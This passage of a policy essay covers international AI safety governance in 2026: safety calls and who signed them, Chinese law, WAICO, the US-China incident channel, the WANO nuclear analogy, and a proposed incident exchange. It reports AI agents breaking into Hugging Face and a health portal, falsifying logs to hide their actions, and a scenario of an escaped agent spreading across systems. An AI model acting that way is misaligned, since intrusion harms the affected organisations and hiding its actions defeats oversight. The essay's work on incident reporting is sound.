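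The list of signatories has serious gaps. Only two of SAFA's three founders signed; Google did not. Bessent took part in the meeting, but BetaKit notes that neither the American nor the Chinese government signed. Britain and Japan were not among the first signatories either, although their leaders attended. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could supervise models in different ways. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, observed that the list of participants included no official EU representatives, although the EU has some of the strongest powers to enforce promises like these.

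Cohere did sign the call, two months after its chief executive accused the leading American labs of forming a cartel. The call may have seemed fairer to him than SAFA because governments helped write it and smaller companies could sign at the start. It remains open to new signatories, so a Chinese lab could still join. The lab would gain some credibility with foreign customers, but might have to admit foreign testers without knowing whether its own government would approve.

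### Chinese promises and Chinese law

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments organised by a domestic industry alliance. They agreed to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses and protect data. Western commitments included similar promises, but the Chinese ones left out the Seoul promise to stop work on a model that was too dangerous. DeepSeek later received an F from the Future of Life Institute, which suggests that signing had produced little that outsiders could examine.

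Chinese law has more force. Since August 2023, a company has needed a security assessment and a registration before offering the public in China a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Officials can withhold permission, so a Chinese company that refuses to comply stands to lose its entire home market. They can also block foreign services that do not comply, so the law sets a condition for market access, much as Europe's does.

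These rules are less useful against the accidents that most worry other countries. Much of the required testing concerns political and other forbidden content. The rules exempt research and services that a company does not offer to the public in China, so they may not cover an experimental agent inside a lab or model weights that only foreigners use. A foreign government that relied on Chinese approval would need to know whether the tests covered its own concerns, such as a model's ability to break into a hospital's computers.

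China also wants to help write the rules elsewhere. In 2025 Xi proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which he said could set rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", as Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reported. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair".

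WAICO's founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and Ethiopia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). At the conference that accompanied the signing, Xi offered 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. Training gives countries that develop little AI a reason to join, much as technical advice did for nuclear operators. WAICO could spread Chinese standards this way, but its members are states, so it would need separate powers or agreements to inspect a company such as DeepSeek, and none appear in its published aims.

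### The call of 21 countries

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the call to 21 countries and the European Commission. They want developers to submit models to mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also ask governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.

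The most ambitious proposal is a possible institution under the United Nations that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI passes a defined level of capability. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) stresses that the statement does not create the institution, define those levels or bind anyone. The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust* describes the statement as a call for binding oversight, which fairly describes its goal but not its legal effect.

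The United States, China and France did not sign, though France led the Paris call seven weeks later. Four countries (Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) supported both texts, and their combined market is small beside America's or China's. But the September group also includes Germany, Spain and Australia. If all its members accepted one test as a condition of sale, they could create the kind of combined L described above. So far they have agreed only that such standards would be desirable.

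The two blocs overlap. Kazakhstan is on Hindustan Times' list of signatories and also helped found WAICO. A country in both groups could ask each for its test reports, and might be the first to notice where their standards agree.

### Washington and Beijing

Presidents Trump and Xi, whose governments have authority over most of the leading labs, agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to begin a dialogue on AI. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, Xi had agreed with President Biden in 2024 that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little cooperation followed.

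In September, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng agreed to add an "incident line", according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. A few days later, Trump and Xi confirmed the dialogue and the channel in Washington. The US calls the dialogue the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump dislikes the word "artificial". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that the White House promised the next exchange by November.

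Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his warning that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks. As of early December, the governments had apparently not published any testing methods or said which incidents would justify using the channel.

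Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese AI, suggested to VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely trigger for using the channel would be an autonomous agent getting into websites or other online systems in either country without permission. He added that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise, officials might learn about an accident from the other country or from the news.

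China has part of a system for reporting incidents. Since November 2025, network operators there have had to report significant cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure. In the United States, the rules come mainly from the states. California generally gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, will give them 72 hours.

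An escaped agent that broke into five new computer systems every hour would reach 20 systems in four hours, 360 in 72 hours and 1,800 in 15 days. A hotline between presidents would be of little use if the responsible company could wait 15 days before telling anyone. Many companies would report sooner, but an arrangement between rival powers should not depend on their doing so.

The channel also has to work despite mistrust between the two countries. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects it to focus on incidents with serious physical or economic consequences, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A narrow scope would limit how much each country had to reveal. Trump has said that because the United States is ahead, "I'm not looking to open it up" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He could still warn Xi about a runaway AI agent without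 explaining how an American company had trained it.

### How far AI resembles nuclear power

WANO brought Soviet and Western nuclear operators together, although it had no power over any of them. It succeeded partly because operators feared the same accident, their plants were easy to count, they seldom competed, they could speak in confidence and their governments consented. AI developers have some of these advantages, and the incidents of 2026 have strengthened their shared fear of an accident.

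OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Australia later said that one of them had entered a government health portal. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests. A United Nations scientific panel concluded that traditional safeguards were failing and recommended learning from aviation and nuclear power, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*.

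The interests of AI labs in different countries are still less closely tied than those of nuclear operators. After Chernobyl, Italy closed its own reactors, although the one that exploded was in another country and had an entirely different design. No rival lab has closed because of the break-in at Hugging Face, and Zhipu, whose model helped in the defence, even got some good publicity. A small accident may send customers to a competitor, but one bad enough to bring harsh laws everywhere would hurt the whole industry. Fear of such an accident gives labs a reason to cooperate, though they may disagree about how likely it is.

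Reactors stay in one place, and the few leading AI labs have large data centres that are hard to hide. But an inspector cannot tell from outside what a data centre is running, and nobody can count the private copies of an open model. VOA puts the number of agents in the Hugging Face attack at nearly 700, and they all came from one safety exercise.

AI models also change much faster than nuclear plants. In the four years between WANO's reviews of a plant, a lab that released a major model every six months would release eight, so most of what reviewers learned from studying one model would soon be out of date. They could instead examine things that change less often, such as how the lab isolates its tests, who can stop an agent and where the lab keeps its logs. There are few enough labs to review this way, but too many people run downloaded models to review them all.

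The clearest difference between AI labs and nuclear utilities is that the labs are commercial rivals. Zhipu and OpenAI can sell to the same company in Singapore, and Anthropic, which accuses Chinese labs of copying its models, is unlikely to let their engineers inspect it. An AI body that could not borrow inspectors from its members would have to hire its own or limit its work to accidents and defences.

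Some incidents can be kept confidential, particularly those that a lab stops before they affect anybody else. Once an agent enters another organisation's computers, that organisation has a right to know, and EU or state law may require a report. Security flaws are a further problem because anyone who learns of one before it is fixed can use it to attack. Chinese rules in force since 2021 require companies to tell the government about flaws in their products within two days, and forbid sharing unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A Chinese lab might therefore break the law by reporting such a flaw to a foreign safety body, and an American lab would worry about who in Beijing might read its reports.

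The last condition, state consent, is only partly met. Chinese spokesman Guo Jiakun said in Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* that China supports talks with the United States and wants the United Nations to have a central role. The United States accepts the talks but resists international bodies. In October the White House's national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said cybersecurity "cannot be turned over to the international institutions" and preferred to work with trusted partners. These positions leave room for a limited exchange between companies, but probably not for one with authority over American labs.

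It was also easier for governments to accept WANO than it would be to accept a similar body for AI, because WANO dealt with civilian power plants and could leave out weapons reactors. An AI model that helps a hospital find faults in its software may also help an army find faults in an enemy's. Officials who tolerate visits to a power station may therefore refuse visits to an AI lab.

### A confidential exchange of incidents

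An incident exchange could avoid some of these problems by sharing very little. It might have regional centres in California, Shanghai, Paris and Singapore, and a small coordinating office. A Chinese lab would report to Shanghai and an American one to California, so neither would have to give its raw records to a foreign organisation. Staff at each centre would remove names and technical secrets, describe the failure in a common format and send that description to the other centres.

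The Hugging Face attack shows what such a report could contain. The agents tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. Every member could be sent a short warning to store its logs where agents cannot alter them and to check whether any have already been altered. A lab could act on the warning within a day, without knowing which company had made the agents or how they had been trained.

Whether labs would join depends partly on how well the centres protect the labs' secrets. Suppose eight labs each send one report a year, and every report saves each of the other labs $2 million. Each lab then receives seven reports, worth $14 million in total. If preparing its own report costs a lab $5 million in staff time and possible embarrassment, membership leaves it $9 million better off.

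If there is also a 30 per cent chance that the report reveals a method worth $50 million to the lab, the expected cost rises by $15 million to $20 million, and the lab stays out. If careful editing reduced that chance to 5 per cent, the expected cost would be $7.5 million and the lab would join. The exchange might therefore get more useful reports by asking for less detail.

A lab could also join, read everything and report nothing. The exchange could withhold warnings from members that never report, but some of them may have had no incidents. Visits would help distinguish those labs from ones that don't report their incidents. Labs might first accept visitors from their own regional centre, as Soviet operators did with WANO, but those visitors might be too friendly with the people they were checking.

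Such an exchange could work without a treaty. The Paris signatories would be well suited to found it, since they have already promised to share warnings. Amandeep Singh Gill, the United Nations envoy for digital technology, has argued that incident sharing cannot rely on "ad hoc arrangements". Chinese labs would probably need Beijing's permission to join, and perhaps an exception to the rule on security flaws. American labs would need assurance that talking to Chinese competitors would not violate export controls or antitrust law.

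The exchange should not handle emergencies by itself. If an agent is still spreading through another country's computers, the lab should alert its government at once so that officials can use the direct channel, because removing secrets from the report first would waste time. The exchange could circulate the lessons afterwards.

The exchange would have even less power over a lab that learned of a danger and carried on. The centres could repeat the warning, send experts or tell the lab's chief executive how badly the lab compared with others. If the exchange reported the lab to its government, it would lose some of its members' trust, as WANO would. It could limit that loss by publishing in advance the narrow circumstances in which it would report a lab, such as when a developer cannot shut down its agent.
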